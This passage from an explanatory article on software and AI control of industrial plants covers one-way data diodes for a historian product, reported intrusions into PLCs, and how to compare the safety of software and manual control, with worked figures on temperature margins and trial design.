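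A read-only historian doesn't need a path back into the plant's controls. Both sets of advice favour sending data out without letting an outside system reach in, and a data diode can enforce this physically by letting data travel only one way. Monocle, Lumaril's free historian, would be much safer behind a diode, provided that it works with one. A diode would also stop Lumaril's control software from sending set points from outside, so a plant that moves from Monocle to the control software has to open a new path into its network.

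The historian still carries some risk. Its records of temperatures and flow rates can reveal a plant's recipe or how much it produces, and CISA warns that a model trained on such data may retain traces of it. A large collection of plant data could also help someone plan a more damaging attack.

### Intrusions into industrial controllers

Hackers affiliated with Iran disrupted PLCs in several US critical-infrastructure sectors, according to an advisory from IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. The attacks disrupted the affected organisations' operations and caused them financial losses. CISA lists local government, water and energy among the affected sectors.

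A Canadian case is closer to the work of Lumaril's grain customer. TechRadar's *Canadian government claims hacktivists are attacking water and energy facilities* reports that intruders changed the temperature and humidity in a farm's grain-drying silo, but somebody noticed in time. The government alert it covers, from October 2025, also describes a case in which intruders degraded a community's water service.

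Nobody blames AI for any of this in the published accounts. But the accounts show that people attack ordinary controllers, including those of small businesses. Outside software with permission to change settings gives attackers another possible way in. A supplier connected to hundreds of plants would also be a more attractive target than any one plant. Limits in the PLC would restrict an intruder who took over the supplier's software, just as they restrict a bug, as long as the software doesn't have permission to change those limits.

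### Is manual control any safer?

The agencies' caution could do harm if plants are less safe when operators run them without AI. Operators get tired, misread screens, mistype numbers and disagree about the right settings. Software checks every reading the same way at any hour. If it also keeps temperatures and pressures steadier, the plant should come close to its limits less often.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the plant does with the steadier process. Suppose a zone's temperature should stay below 200 °C. Under manual control, it averages 180 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the software cuts the deviation to 6 °C, a reduction of 25%, similar to the drop in variability that Imubit reported at Oxbow. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, the zone would spend the following time above 200 °C in a year of 8,000 operating hours:

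| Control | Average | Standard deviation | Hours above 200 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 180 °C | 8 °C | 50 |
| Software, same average | 180 °C | 6 °C | 3 |
| Software, moderately hotter | 185 °C | 6 °C | 50 |
| Software, much hotter | 188 °C | 6 °C | 182 |

The software makes the plant much safer if the average temperature stays the same. But if running hotter raises output, a supplier paid for extra production has a reason to use up the safety margin. At 185 °C, the plant gets some extra output at the same risk as under manual control, and at 188 °C it is worse off than it was under manual control. Plants should therefore decide how much of the improvement to keep as safety before the software is set to optimize for profit.

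Software can also replace many small mistakes with a few large ones. A tired operator's mistakes affect one line for one shift, while a faulty update could affect every customer on the same day. Suppliers can reduce this risk by updating a few plants first and waiting before they update the rest.

Accident records would be the most direct way to compare manual and software control, but serious accidents are too rare. If a plant had one every 50 years under manual control and software halved that rate, it would take about 12 years, with 100 plants under each kind of control, to have even a fifty-fifty chance of seeing a clear difference.

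Tracking more frequent warning signs would give an answer sooner. If a plant's safety system activates once a month under manual control and half as often with software, the comparison would need about 24 months of operation under each. Twelve plants that alternated between the two could collect that much data in four months. They should also count breached limits and emergency takeovers, and compare periods with similar materials and output, since a plant can become safer just by slowing down.

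The comparison has to be fair to the operators. If they take over whenever something looks wrong, the manual hours will include the worst moments, some of which the software may have caused. Any trouble that follows an emergency takeover should therefore count against the period in which the trouble began. The comparison should also include start-ups, shutdowns and lost connections, because the software may perform well in steady production and leave the hardest work to people.

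The cooling trials in commercial buildings came closest to this design, but the AI took turns with another automatic controller, and overheating is much less dangerous in a shop than in a reactor. A similar trial in a chemical plant, with results open to outsiders, would be far more useful to a safety engineer than another report of higher yield.
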